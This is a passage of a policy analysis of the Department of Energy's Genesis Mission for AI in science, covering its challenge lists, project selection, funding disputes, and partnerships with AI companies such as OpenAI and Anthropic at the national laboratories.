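The Department of Energy (DOE) published 26 challenges for the mission on 12 February 2026. It had earlier called them "lighthouse challenges", as Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*. DOE's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* gives each one a page on the problem, how AI might help, why DOE should do the work, and the expected benefit to the country. The challenges divide among DOE's three aims for the mission roughly as follows.

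| Aim | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and industry | 12 | Nuclear power, fusion, the grid, underground energy, critical minerals, water, nuclear clean-up, buildings, data centres, manufacturing, biotechnology, microelectronics |
| Discovery science | 6 | Quantum algorithms, quantum systems, materials, particle accelerators, fundamental physics, automated laboratories |
| National security | 8 | Weapons materials, weapons design and production, weapons experiments, safety reviews at weapons plants, historic nuclear records, nuclear emergencies, proliferation, tracing nuclear material |

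Several items could go in more than one row. For example, IFP counts experiments at weapons facilities as basic science and puts critical minerals under national security.

Some challenges set numerical targets that an outsider could check. DOE wants AI to help the nuclear industry bring reactors into service at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half. For the electricity grid, it wants decisions 20 to 100 times faster and an improvement of at least 10% in cost and reliability. The challenge on fundamental physics has no such target, and it would be hard to set a sensible one. It describes a model that would learn from particle collisions, nuclear decays and sky surveys, then propose extensions to current theory.

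DOE's explanations of why it should do the work also vary in strength. The case for radioactive waste is strong because DOE has more than 30 years of operating data from plants that process it and about 90 million gallons still to treat, and no one else has those records or that problem. The case for buildings is much weaker. That page cites DOE's expertise, research facilities and partnerships, but many universities and firms also study buildings.

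IFP found that DOE had drawn most of the challenges from existing laboratory projects. Idaho National Laboratory was already modelling reactors on computers, and a laboratory in Colorado was modelling the grid. This gave the programme experienced teams and a realistic place to start. It also meant that the laboratories' current interests strongly influenced its scope.

### From 26 challenges to 33

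The other agencies joined in July 2026. GovCIO Media & Research's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reported that more than 15 were taking part and that the list of challenges had grown to 33. The new list, in the Department of Energy's (DOE) *Genesis Mission*, has four challenges on health, five on industry, seven on infrastructure and energy, eight on discovery, and nine on threats to the country. The list grew by seven, but DOE appears to have merged several weapons challenges, which would mean that more than seven subjects are new.

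The first list barely covered health, but the list now includes chronic disease, childhood cancer, drug discovery and the care of veterans. Each of these combines DOE's computers with another agency's data or expertise. Childhood cancers, for instance, are hundreds of rare diseases, and a single hospital sees too few cases of most of them to train a useful model. The Department of Health and Human Services, which has a national network of cancer centres, would supply the data, and DOE would supply the computing. The partners plan to use federated learning, which trains a model on records held in different places without collecting them in one database.

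The Department of Veterans Affairs set a precedent for this arrangement. It has worked with DOE since 2016 and keeps copies of its clinical and genetic data in a secure part of Oak Ridge. According to the July list, the collaboration has led to more than 50 publications and to AI models trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, from clinical text.

Ethan Klein, a White House technology official, told reporters that the agencies' work on health and biotechnology had "a tremendous amount of overlap" (FedScoop, 2026). He meant this as a reason to coordinate. It would also be a reason to give some of the work to one agency and stop it at the others, but the July list does not do this.

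The mission has also changed how agencies run older programmes. NIH's *Bio Genesis Mission* presents the institutes' part as its own mission to double the pace of biomedical innovation. NSF now directs Genesis-related proposals through its existing programmes. UIDP, a network of universities and companies, observed that a national pool of computing for AI researchers seemed increasingly to serve only the Genesis Mission.

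### What DOE and its partners are building

Gil told Congress in December 2025 that "the data is the heart of the equation". Scientists rarely recorded their results with AI in mind, so DOE wants to label its data field by field and record where each item came from.

DOE's archive of nuclear experiments needs even more work. Much of it is notes, drawings and photographs from the past eighty years. The department plans to use AI to read the documents, reconstruct the shapes of objects in the drawings and link them to test results. Scientists could then simulate an old experiment and compare the simulation with what happened.

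Some of this data will go into scientific foundation models. A foundation model learns general patterns from a large collection of data, and specialists then adapt it to particular tasks. The proposed model of nuclear waste treatment would learn from laboratory tests, pilot plants and full-size facilities. Engineers could use it to predict whether a process that works with a small sample will also work in a full-size facility, where many such processes fail.

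Other models are much narrower, including surrogates, which are the laboratories' fast approximations of slow simulations. Surrogates can make digital twins fast enough for operators to use while they work. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular machine or system, often updated with measurements from the real one.

AI agents can connect these tools. An agent plans a series of steps, runs the necessary software, looks at the results and decides what to do next. In an automated laboratory, it can also direct physical equipment:

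1. A model suggests a material that may have the properties scientists want.
2. Robots make a sample.
3. Instruments measure it.
4. The model uses the measurements to choose the next sample.

Faster planning can save a great deal of time when robots can make and test samples quickly, but it helps less when each test takes a month. DOE's laboratories have done this kind of work with materials for years, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory now has a platform for microbes that live without oxygen. NSF is paying for 20 more laboratories that researchers can program remotely, according to Mark Skinner of SSTI, an organisation that follows innovation policy.

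DOE is also making a general assistant for scientific computing, Genesis-Science-1. The company Arcee AI leads its development, and DOE's laboratories supply scientific material (Arcee AI, *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, 2026). DOE plans to release the weights so that laboratories can run the model on their own computers and keep the same version for years.

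The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* describes how developers will train the model in "workbenches" that reproduce real research problems. One might contain an old Fortran program, a half-finished set of simulations and contradictory records. The model has to make a plan, run tools in an isolated environment, recover when they fail, and write a report. The system records each command, code change and dataset so that another researcher can check the work. People must approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources.

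Outside groups can offer data, test problems and expert reviewers. The Department of Energy (2026) puts each offer through five checks: scientific fit, rights to the material, readiness of the experts and tests, technical compatibility, and final selection.

### One project, from question to product

A project led by Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, shows how a challenge is turned into specific research. The company is developing SPARC, a machine that will use magnets to hold extremely hot hydrogen plasma. SPARC should show that a compact machine can get more energy from fusion than it uses to heat the plasma. The plasma can become unstable within thousandths of a second and may damage the machine, so operators need to know how the plasma will behave before they change the settings.

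Detailed simulations can help, but many take too long to guide operators between experiments. The company's team will therefore build a digital twin of SPARC. DOE's page on the fusion challenge describes the general method, in which researchers train surrogate models on the results of detailed simulations and combine models of the plasma, the surrounding materials and the rest of the facility. They build the laws of physics into the models so that predictions cannot, for example, violate conservation of energy. They can then try many settings on the computer and choose the most promising for the real machine.

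The expected product is a working digital twin that the team can use to simulate SPARC and improve its operation. The team can test the twin directly by comparing its predictions with SPARC's measurements. Because SPARC is new and has no long operating record, the twin must at first rely on simulations and on what scientists have learned from other machines. It will probably be least reliable when SPARC does something no earlier machine has done.

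This project is much easier to define than the broader challenge it belongs to, which aims to speed up the delivery of fusion power. It fits DOE's long-standing mission in fusion, but the company that leads it will also be the first to benefit. Its value to everyone else depends on how much of the method and data other fusion researchers can reuse.

### How DOE chose the projects

Six DOE offices ran the main competition, and NNSA was not among them. The offices covered science, critical minerals, environmental clean-up, nuclear energy, electricity, and oil, gas and geothermal energy, according to *The Genesis Mission*, the New Jersey Institute of Technology's copy of the announcement.

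*The Genesis Mission*, the Department of Energy (DOE) grants notice, offered Phase I awards to small teams and Phase II awards to large ones. A Phase II team had to include a national laboratory, a company and a university or other non-profit, and any of them could lead. Small teams that win Phase I awards can later apply for Phase II, so DOE can start many projects cheaply and expand only the best. A second competition for both phases is due in the 2027 fiscal year.

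Teams first submitted a letter naming their main and secondary subjects and their senior researchers, according to *Genesis Mission*, Mississippi State University's guidance for its staff. DOE then put the full applications through merit review. The competition drew the largest response to any funding opportunity in the department's history.

On 22 July 2026, DOE announced 278 selections. Universities led 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Companies were more often partners than leaders, with 157 taking part. The largest project was a three-year, $60 million effort on nuclear energy. Winners also gained access to the Platform's computers, agent software and commercial models. DOE still had to negotiate the awards and could cancel any selection during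 negotiations.

The SPARC project was in a second group of awards, announced on 8 October. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 Phase II awards, worth a combined $159 million, and mentions six more from Phase I. It gives the first year's total as 297 projects, one more than the sum of the two announcements.

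Some of the October projects have specific goals. The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold and use it to train models. Fermilab, a DOE physics laboratory, will develop ways to design chips that survive radiation and extreme cold. Others, such as MIT's plan to combine AI with calculations in particle physics, are more open-ended, which is reasonable for a science programme but makes them harder to judge against a deadline.

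### What the scope leaves out

The February list had almost nothing on medicine, space or agriculture, because DOE wrote it around its own work. The July expansion removed most of those limits.

The remaining omissions follow the administration's energy policy. The list includes nuclear power, fusion, oil, gas and geothermal energy, but wind and solar power have no challenge of their own. DOE plans to use one of its main climate models to predict water supplies over weeks to years, but climate change itself is not one of the challenges. The laboratories can still study these subjects with other funding. The omissions mainly affect which researchers can get Genesis awards and priority on the Platform.

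No challenge covers the security testing of commercial AI models either, so a weapons laboratory needs a separate assignment for that work.

It is harder to say whether the mission includes building frontier AI. Most of its projects do not involve this. Their researchers use commercial models or train specialised ones, such as a model of a plasma or an enzyme. Genesis-Science-1 is broader, but it is meant to help with scientific computing, and its developer, Arcee, is much smaller than the companies that make the leading models. Arcee's largest earlier model has 400 billion weights and uses only some of them at a time.

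DOE's challenge on fundamental physics goes further, proposing "AI reasoning models at unprecedented scale", and Argonne's consortium aims to build "self-improving" models. Here, self-improvement could simply mean that a model learns from each new experiment. But DOE has not clearly distinguished that from AI that designs better AI, which raises much more serious safety questions. A short definition in the next version of the list would help.

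### Open science and weapons work on one platform

The Platform has to serve both university chemists who want to publish their results and weapons designers who may not be free to publish theirs. Gil and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler argued in an article that scientists who use AI should make their data, methods and code available for public scrutiny.

The order leaves the details of separation to the Energy Secretary, who must follow the rules on classified information, set strict controls on data and vet everyone who uses the Platform. In practice, not everyone on a shared platform has access to the same computers. The weapons laboratories already do their classified work on separate networks. They can copy an open model onto a classified network and train it further there, but they cannot freely send it back, because its weights may then contain classified information.

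Separate funding also helps. The six offices that ran the public competition handle civilian work, while NNSA issued its own request in late 2025 for ideas on national-security AI from companies and researchers. The weapons laboratories can take part in both civilian and national-security work. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of the July projects, on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*.

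Some of the challenges require combining classified and unclassified information. Analysts looking for secret nuclear programmes want to combine public satellite images with intelligence. Emergency teams would combine readings from radiation detectors with classified reports. DOE says it still has to develop "cross-classification data governance" for the emergency system, meaning rules and software that control which information can move between networks. It also wants human approval and records that auditors can check.

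The Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rule also applies to a machine's output, so an AI agent that combined harmless public facts in the wrong way could create a secret on an open computer. Controlling who can see each dataset would not prevent this, so DOE would also have to check what the agents produce. Biology presents a similar risk, but the law does not impose the same secrecy there. LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, sees the mission as an opportunity to update the government's oversight of research that could do harm as well as good, since AI, large datasets and automated laboratories all speed up such research.

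### Too many goals?

IFP supports the mission but thinks DOE is trying to do too much, since the Manhattan Project had one goal and this mission has 26. It also argues that DOE has not decided whether it mainly wants to solve the challenges or build a platform for all of science. A shared platform needs common standards and easy access, while a team cleaning up nuclear waste may need a special model and a few experts who know the plant. DOE could do both, but each would take staff and money from the other.

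The competition added to the confusion because its 21 subject areas only partly matched the 26 challenges, as IFP found. NNSA didn't take part in the competition, which probably explains some of the mismatch, but applicants still had to work out which list mattered. The Good Science Project, which campaigns for better research funding, agreed with IFP's criticism and called the mission "likely far too ambitious".

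Gil's main answer is to describe the Platform as an instrument. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reported that in February 2026 he spoke of an "internet of science" and of building the world's most capable scientific instrument. This is a good reply to the complaint about numbers, because nobody objects to an X-ray source serving many kinds of scientist. But the builders of an X-ray source have to specify its brightness, cost and number of experimental stations in advance, and the order contains nothing as precise for the Platform.

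Gil wants quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028 and commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). He told FedScoop that DOE would demonstrate an early version of its work during 2026. These targets make parts of the mission clearer, though fusion and quantum computing both depend on much besides AI. He also told Congress that the other agencies had approached DOE to avoid duplication and to use what it was building.

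IFP recommends a handful of goals with measurable results, in areas where the government has a particular advantage. It suggests basic science, classified research and problems that need national coordination, such as the grid. All the laboratories could compete for the work, and their existing projects would continue. A short list like this would make the programme easier to explain and check, but IFP recognises its political drawbacks. It would favour some laboratories over others, and members of Congress might oppose a programme that did little for their states. The longer list that the White House announced in July had something to offer more than 15 agencies.

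## Paying for the new work and counting what it displaces

President Trump created the Genesis Mission almost two months into the 2026 fiscal year, and it had no appropriation of its own. DOE has paid for most of its share with money that Congress had provided for the department's ordinary research. This makes the cost hard to determine, because an announcement of $300 million may refer to extra spending or to grants that DOE would have made anyway under another name.

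### Where an agency can find the money

A new appropriation is the clearest source of money, since Congress decides the amount, the purpose and how long the agency has to commit it. It is also slow, because DOE starts preparing a request more than a year before the money is due and Congress often misses its own deadline. A stopgap law called a continuing resolution then keeps agencies at about the previous year's funding and normally forbids new programmes.

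Congress can also appropriate money outside the annual bills, as it did in the tax and spending law of July 2025, which Republicans call the One Big Beautiful Bill. Section 50404 provided $150 million for laboratories and companies to build AI models together, according to Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-organization* (2025). The law also gave NNSA $115 million for AI.

Without new money, officials can redirect what they have. The Office of Science, which funds most of DOE's basic research, has one large account, but DOE's recent appropriations acts require the department to follow a table that divides the account among programmes such as fusion and nuclear physics. Officials have a lot of freedom within each programme's line. The head of nuclear physics, for example, can let some grants expire and spend the money on AI models of the atomic nucleus, often without telling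 Congress.

Moving money from one line to another is called reprogramming. DOE must usually give the appropriations committees 30 days' notice if a change exceeds $5 million or 10% of the line, whichever is less. It may not reprogram money to start a new programme or to add funds where Congress has refused them, although the Secretary can waive these rules for reasons such as national security. Moving money to a different account, for example from the Office of Science to NNSA, is called a transfer, and a statute must permit it.

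DOE has already had trouble with such limits. In its own figures for fiscal 2025, it shifted money from wind and solar power to water and geothermal power. The Government Accountability Office found that any spending above what Congress had appropriated would be illegal, AIP reported.

Laboratory directors have a smaller source of money of their own. Each laboratory charges its incoming projects a percentage and spends the proceeds on research that its staff propose. The cap on this spending is about 6 or 7% of the budget, depending on the laboratory. DOE's rules forbid directors from using the money to top up a project the department already funds or to get around a limit set by Congress. The money is good for trying out an idea, but it takes a little from each of the laboratory's other projects.

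Another agency can also hire a laboratory, usually under the Economy Act of 1932 or DOE's own laws. The customer pays the cost, and the money keeps its original restrictions, so funds that Congress gave NIH for health research can pay for cancer modelling at Oak Ridge but not for a fusion code. Such agreements can move large sums between departments with little public attention. In September 2026, Representative Rosa DeLauro announced that the Defense Department had signed one, unrelated to AI, to receive money from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (fusiforms, *September 4th 2026*, 2026).

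### The Genesis ledger

The mission has used most of these sources. The table lists the main sums by date. They overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice.

| Date | Sum | What kind of money | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $265 million for AI at DOE, including NNSA | New, from the tax and spending law | One-off |
| December 2025 | Over $320 million in first awards | Mostly existing DOE budgets, plus some of the July 2025 money | Varies by project |
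| January 2026 | About $8.4 billion for the whole Office of Science in fiscal 2026 | Regular appropriation; the request came before Genesis existed | One year |
| March 2026 | $293 million call for proposals | Mostly existing DOE budgets | Nine months to three years |
| April 2026 | $1.2 billion requested for an AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027 | Largely moved from the Office of Science; both chambers rejected it | One year |
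| May 2026 | $60 million for two AI supercomputers in the House bill | Part of a proposed increase for science; not enacted | One year |
| July 2026 | More than $5 billion in commitments | From 20 agencies, including DOE | Several periods |
| October 2026 | $159 million for 12 large projects and $30 million for robotics | DOE money | Mostly three years |
| November 2026 | Up to $467.8 million in the Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | Ceiling on Genesis work in three DOE offices; not enacted | One year |

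In its December announcement, reproduced in insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025), DOE credited both the tax law and "other DOE appropriations" for funding the first awards. IFP found that most of the money for these awards and for the March call came from regular appropriations, including funds for existing Office of Science work, or from the laboratories' discretionary funds. Even if all the new civilian money had gone into the first awards, it would have covered less than half of them.

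The March call is an example of redirection. The Office of Science's page on the call lists seven of the office's existing programmes as taking part, including nuclear physics, fusion and biology. A nuclear physicist could therefore win a Genesis award partly funded by the programme that would otherwise have supported a conventional grant. Small teams get $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, while the call offered large teams $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. Because the award periods differ, the $293 million should not be treated as one year's spending.

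### What the $5 billion amounts to

The much larger figure from July covers research awards, future funding opportunities, datasets and facilities from 20 agencies, according to UIDP's *3-Minute Read* (2026). An existing dataset can be very useful to researchers, but offering it does not add to an agency's research budget.

AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reported some of the main parts:

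- DOE put over $250 million from its own budget into the first research awards.
- The Defense Department was "on track" to commit over $200 million from fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion from fiscal 2027.
- NASA's head estimated that the agency would contribute over $100 million in the next few years.

These add up to about $1.85 billion, well under half of the $5 billion total. The Defense Department's 2027 contribution is about a quarter of the total, and Congress had not yet appropriated that year's money when officials announced it.

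The parts of the $5 billion cover different periods, so the total has no exact annual figure. If agencies spent it over two years, the $2.5 billion a year would equal about 30% of the Office of Science's 2026 budget. The annual share would be about 20% over three years and about 12% over five. Most of the money would not come from that budget, however. DOE's own $250 million is about 3% of the office's annual budget, or 1% a year if spent over three years.

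Companies have promised $2.5 billion more, mostly in computing and access to models, which DOE cannot use to pay a graduate student.

### Congress and the 2027 request

In its 2027 budget, the administration asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support Genesis and build AI supercomputers. It also asked for a cut to the Office of Science of about $1.26 billion from its 2026 level. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* describes the $1.2 billion as a reallocation from the Office of Science to the new office. Together, the two offices would have had slightly less than the Office of Science had in 2026.

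Some scientists had expected this. When DOE announced its new AI and fusion offices in late 2025, Adrian Cho reported fears that the department would carve the offices out of the Office of Science. "We can't abandon the rest of science," a longtime DOE observer warned him.

House appropriators proposed no money for the new office and a small increase for the Office of Science. They offered $60 million for Equinox and Lux, AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, but the administration had wanted $1.2 billion for those two and a third machine, Solstice. According to AIP's *The Week of May 25, 2026* (2026), the committee would not fund any more AI supercomputers until it better understood their infrastructure needs and future operating costs. It also asked DOE for a briefing on future support for Genesis.

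This was a reasonable demand. A supercomputer needs electricity, staff and eventually a replacement, so a large purchase forces later Congresses to keep spending or abandon the machine. But delay also causes problems, because AI chips age quickly and DOE's researchers cannot train large models on a machine that is still waiting for approval.

The Senate's draft was more favorable to the mission, allowing DOE to spend up to $467.8 million without requiring it to spend that much. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reported that by late November Congress had not finished the 2027 bills and DOE was running at 2026 levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Darío Gil told her that "we are limited by funding" and that the mission could not succeed at the intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own. He had already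 asked for more research money and a bipartisan law on Genesis in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

### Did DOE divert research money?

Almeida (2026) alleged in an April article, *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI*, that nuclear physicists had learned in March that their programme budgets would fall by about a third, even though Congress had kept the Office of Science's funding fairly steady. Almeida was writing for Granted AI, which sells software for finding and writing grants, and the article did not cite a DOE document for its central claim.

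According to that claim, Genesis would take 10% from every Office of Science programme. In nuclear physics, running the accelerators and other facilities already took more than half of an $866 million budget. The article said that an 18% cut left about $196 million for research. Taking out the Genesis share would then leave no money to renew the roughly one-third of ordinary grants that expired that year.

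*High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP)* (Rameika, 2026), a DOE presentation to physicists in May, gives the same total budget and puts research at 23% of it, or about $199 million. Operations took 57% and construction the rest. But the slides do not mention a 10% contribution to Genesis.

The size of the loss also depends heavily on what the 10% applied to. A tenth of the research money would be about $20 million, a painful but manageable loss. A tenth of the whole programme would be $87 million, and if managers could not cut operations or construction, research would lose nearly half its money. The second reading better explains the warning that no grants could be renewed, but it is also the one that most needs a document to support it.

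Rameika's slides show physics programmes preparing data and small AI models for Genesis. They also show that DOE had asked its science advisers how to "prioritize" the office's resources to speed up the use of AI. So the department was openly considering how to use existing resources for AI. This makes some displacement likely but does not establish how much took place.

In November, Clare Zhang of AIP interviewed Gil about the mission's first year and the rest of DOE's science budget. Zhang wrote that Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

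The two sides may mean different things by "diverting". If nuclear physics money pays for AI research in nuclear physics, it stays in the programme Congress provided it for. Gil could then fairly deny that DOE had diverted it, while a physicist whose grant DOE did not renew could fairly say that Genesis had displaced the work and the students it supported.

DOE could settle most of the argument by publishing, for each programme, how much it contributed to Genesis awards, what it had planned to do with that money, and how many expiring grants it renewed compared with earlier years. The renewal figures would need careful interpretation, because rising operating costs also reduce the money available for grants. There is good evidence that Genesis draws heavily on existing research budgets, but the claim of a uniform 10% levy remains unproven without these figures.

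### Cuts elsewhere in federal science

The administration's 2027 request would have displaced far more research than the first Genesis awards. Its proposed cuts to the Office of Science were uneven, and House appropriators reversed most of them in their bill.

| Part of the Office of Science | Change requested for 2027 | Change in the House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Whole office | −15% | +1% |
| Biological and environmental research | −54% | −6% |
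| High energy physics research | −17% | −1% |
| Nuclear physics research | −17% | −6% |
| Fusion | −6% | −1% |

Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) reports a $404 million difference between the two proposals for biology and environmental research. The programme would have lost more than DOE offered in the whole March call, and the request included no money for its atmospheric research. By contrast, APS News (2026) reported a proposed 12% increase for NNSA, so the administration was not simply trying to shrink DOE.

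The request included a deeper cut for NSF, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. Congress had largely refused similar cuts for 2026, including one of $325 million at NIST. But researchers may not receive all the money Congress appropriates. APS News reported that the White House budget office was unusually slow to release 2026 funds to NSF and NIH, and that some scientists feared it would ask Congress to cancel money already appropriated, as it had in 2025.

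The American Association for the Advancement of Science wrote in a letter, reported by AIP, that by May 2026 NSF had lost 30% of its staff and its spending had fallen by 59% since 2025. In October, Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quoted a New York Times finding that NSF had withheld $1.4 billion that Congress intended for research over the past year. That amount was about a fifth of the agency's main research budget and more than four times the first round of Genesis awards.

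The NSF money was separate from the Genesis dispute and raised a different legal question. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president delay some spending and ask Congress to cancel it, but it does not let an administration withhold money simply because it dislikes the programme. An agency can therefore break the rules by withholding money as well as by moving it.

On the same day in July that the White House announced the $5 billion, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told lawmakers that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026).

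### Should the money be spread or concentrated?

Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, welcomed the $293 million call but worried that it came alongside a 55% cut to NSF. He told Liu that NSF had supported the research behind AI for decades, and that the next advances might come from biologists, mathematicians or cognitive scientists. DOE cannot easily replace that broad support with grants for listed challenges.

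AI for science also needs new measurements. A materials model learns from experiments, some of which have no obvious connection to AI when they begin but still need funding. Almeida argues that if Genesis underfunds such work, its Platform will eventually rely on outdated data. This argument is more convincing for fields with few measurements than for those whose archives already hold unanalysed data. IFP, which wants Congress to fund a clearer version of Genesis, also wants DOE to keep paying for small, early ideas. It notes that AI will not speed up every science equally, since some fields lack the necessary data or instruments.

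Evidence that the cuts have already slowed AI research is weaker. A researcher at the University of North Carolina told Liu that his department had limited recruitment to three graduate researchers for lack of funding. But the limit began in 2024, before the present administration took office, so the recent cuts cannot have caused it.

There is still a serious argument for concentrating money. A supercomputer or automated laboratory is useless when half built, and ten programmes that each buy a tenth of the necessary equipment may all fail. Once built, a shared tool can help many fields. Gil said in April that "the only thing we don't have a luxury on is time," and he also thinks the United States cannot wait for a larger budget because China will not wait.

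This argument weakens as the cut to other research grows. If DOE moved 3% of its science budget into AI tools and the lost projects were of average value, the remaining research would have to become only about 3% more productive to make up for them, which seems quite plausible. The 2027 request would have cut the Office of Science by 15%, so the remaining research would have had to become nearly 18% more productive to compensate. Gil's goal of doubling productivity would be more than enough, but the goal is for a decade from now, and the cuts would have come in the first year.

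The Energy Sciences Coalition's *ESC FY 2026 Office of Science Conference Statement* (2025) proposed a way to avoid the choice. The coalition, which represents universities, companies and scientific societies, asked Congress for at least $8.6 billion for the Office of Science in 2026. Once the office's core needs were met, the coalition would support up to $5 billion more for Genesis, quantum computing, fusion and microelectronics. For 2027 it wanted $9.5 billion for the office, according to the Association of American Universities. The coalition's members would receive much of this money, but its order of priorities still makes sense. However, Congress provided less than the coalition's minimum for 2026, so under those priorities Genesis would not yet receive any of the extra money.

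## Working with AI companies: agreements, computers and land

Even with a full budget, DOE could not do frontier AI work alone. Companies train the leading models, design the chips that run them and build most of the large data centres. Los Alamos used to be ahead of industry in computing, and in 1976 it installed the Cray-1, then the world's fastest computer. But Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* quotes Aric Hagberg, head of the laboratory's computational sciences division, as saying "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here."

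Companies also gain from working with the laboratories. A weapons laboratory has secure networks, staff cleared to use them, and problems hard enough to show what a model can do. Other laboratories have experimental data and instruments that no company owns, and DOE has guarded land with room for power plants. The chance to gain influence also attracts companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) describes its partnership as a chance to "help guide" how AI reshapes world politics.

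### Five forms of agreement

The table gives the usual terms of the main agreements. Negotiators can change many of them.

| Agreement | Who pays | Who owns the results | Who may see the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) | Each side covers its share; the company may also pay the laboratory | Each side usually owns what its staff invent; the company can license the laboratory's inventions, and the government may use them all free | The partners, who can keep new results private for up to five years |
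| User-facility agreement | DOE, if the user will publish; otherwise the user pays the full cost | Usually the user | Everyone after publication, or only the user if it paid the full cost |
| Memorandum of understanding | Each side covers its own costs | Left to a later agreement | Left to a later agreement |
| Purchase | The government | The laboratory owns the machine and the results; the supplier keeps its designs and software | The laboratory, and the supplier if the contract allows it |
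| Lease of federal land | The company, which builds at its own expense and pays rent | The company | The company and its customers |

Under a CRADA, a laboratory can contribute staff time, equipment and expertise, but it cannot give the company money. This stops officials from using a CRADA to buy something without a purchasing contract. A user-facility agreement is simpler because the terms are standard. For example, a company can use the Frontier supercomputer for free if its proposal wins time and it publishes the results.

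A memorandum of understanding is quick to sign because it usually imposes no binding commitments. In December 2025 DOE announced agreements with 24 companies and other organisations that wanted to work on the Genesis Mission, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. Interest was wide, but each partner still needed a more detailed agreement before it could handle sensitive data or do joint research.

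Companies have since promised products as well. On 22 July 2026, the Department of Energy announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners. In October, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others were contributing tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium. Credits let scientists start work without waiting for an appropriation. However, a credit's face value normally reflects the seller's prices, which may be far above its costs. Scientists who build their software around a free product may also have to pay for it later.

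### Company models at the weapons laboratories

Before Los Alamos National Laboratory became an OpenAI customer, it worked with the company to examine whether advanced models could help someone create a biological weapon. It also assessed o1, an early model designed to reason through a problem before answering. In January 2025, the two agreed to put o1 or a related model on Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos shares with the Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Microsoft, then OpenAI's main supplier of computing, also took part.

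That May, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of a newer model, o3, Vox reported. The laboratory's Venado computer has 2,560 Nvidia chips that combine an ordinary processor with a graphics processor, and another 920 with ordinary processors only. By August the laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed plutonium ageing and protection against biological threats among the subjects scientists would use it to study.

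Scientists use the model from their desks, much as other people use ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos National Laboratory, told Vox he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it". A year into the partnership, the laboratory reported that use had increased. This is good evidence that staff find the model helpful, but it does not show how much better or faster their research has become.

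Venado's move to a classified network also cut off unclassified projects that had been using it. Los Alamos plans to replace the lost capacity with two new machines, Mission for weapons research and Vision for more open science. Vox wrote that both were due in summer 2026. In mid-July, NNSA (2026) still described them as machines that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) would build with Nvidia's chips.

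The advantage of running a model on an isolated computer is that OpenAI cannot switch it off from outside, and scientists' questions never reach the company's servers. But the laboratory must bring in each new version by hand, so it can fall behind. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before Los Alamos announced that o3 was running on the classified system.

OpenAI did not give a price in its January announcement or say who would own discoveries that scientists made with its model. It described a "careful and selective review of use cases" for work on nuclear security, with safety advice from its own researchers with security clearances. The company therefore expected some say in how weapons laboratories used its product. The review could catch a dangerous use, but it could also cause a dispute if the laboratory considered that use essential.

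The government soon had a dispute of this kind with Anthropic. The company would not let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that act without human involvement. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), Claude was then available across Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 people, and at Lawrence Berkeley. DOE began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's products, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026). NNSA had been working with Anthropic on a tool to recognise when people were seeking nuclear knowledge for harmful purposes.

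A second interruption came in June, when the government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national-security grounds. Anthropic responded by disabling both for all customers, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Later that month, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some NSA staff could no longer use Mythos 5. By October, Anthropic was again among the companies offering resources to the Genesis Mission.

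### Computers built with vendors

DOE bought its exascale computers under ordinary contracts, but in October 2025 it announced a different arrangement for some of its AI computers. A DOE official told Reuters that the department would host the computers, companies would supply them and the capital, and both would share the computing power.

| Computer | Laboratory | Main companies | Chips | Schedule announced in October 2025 |
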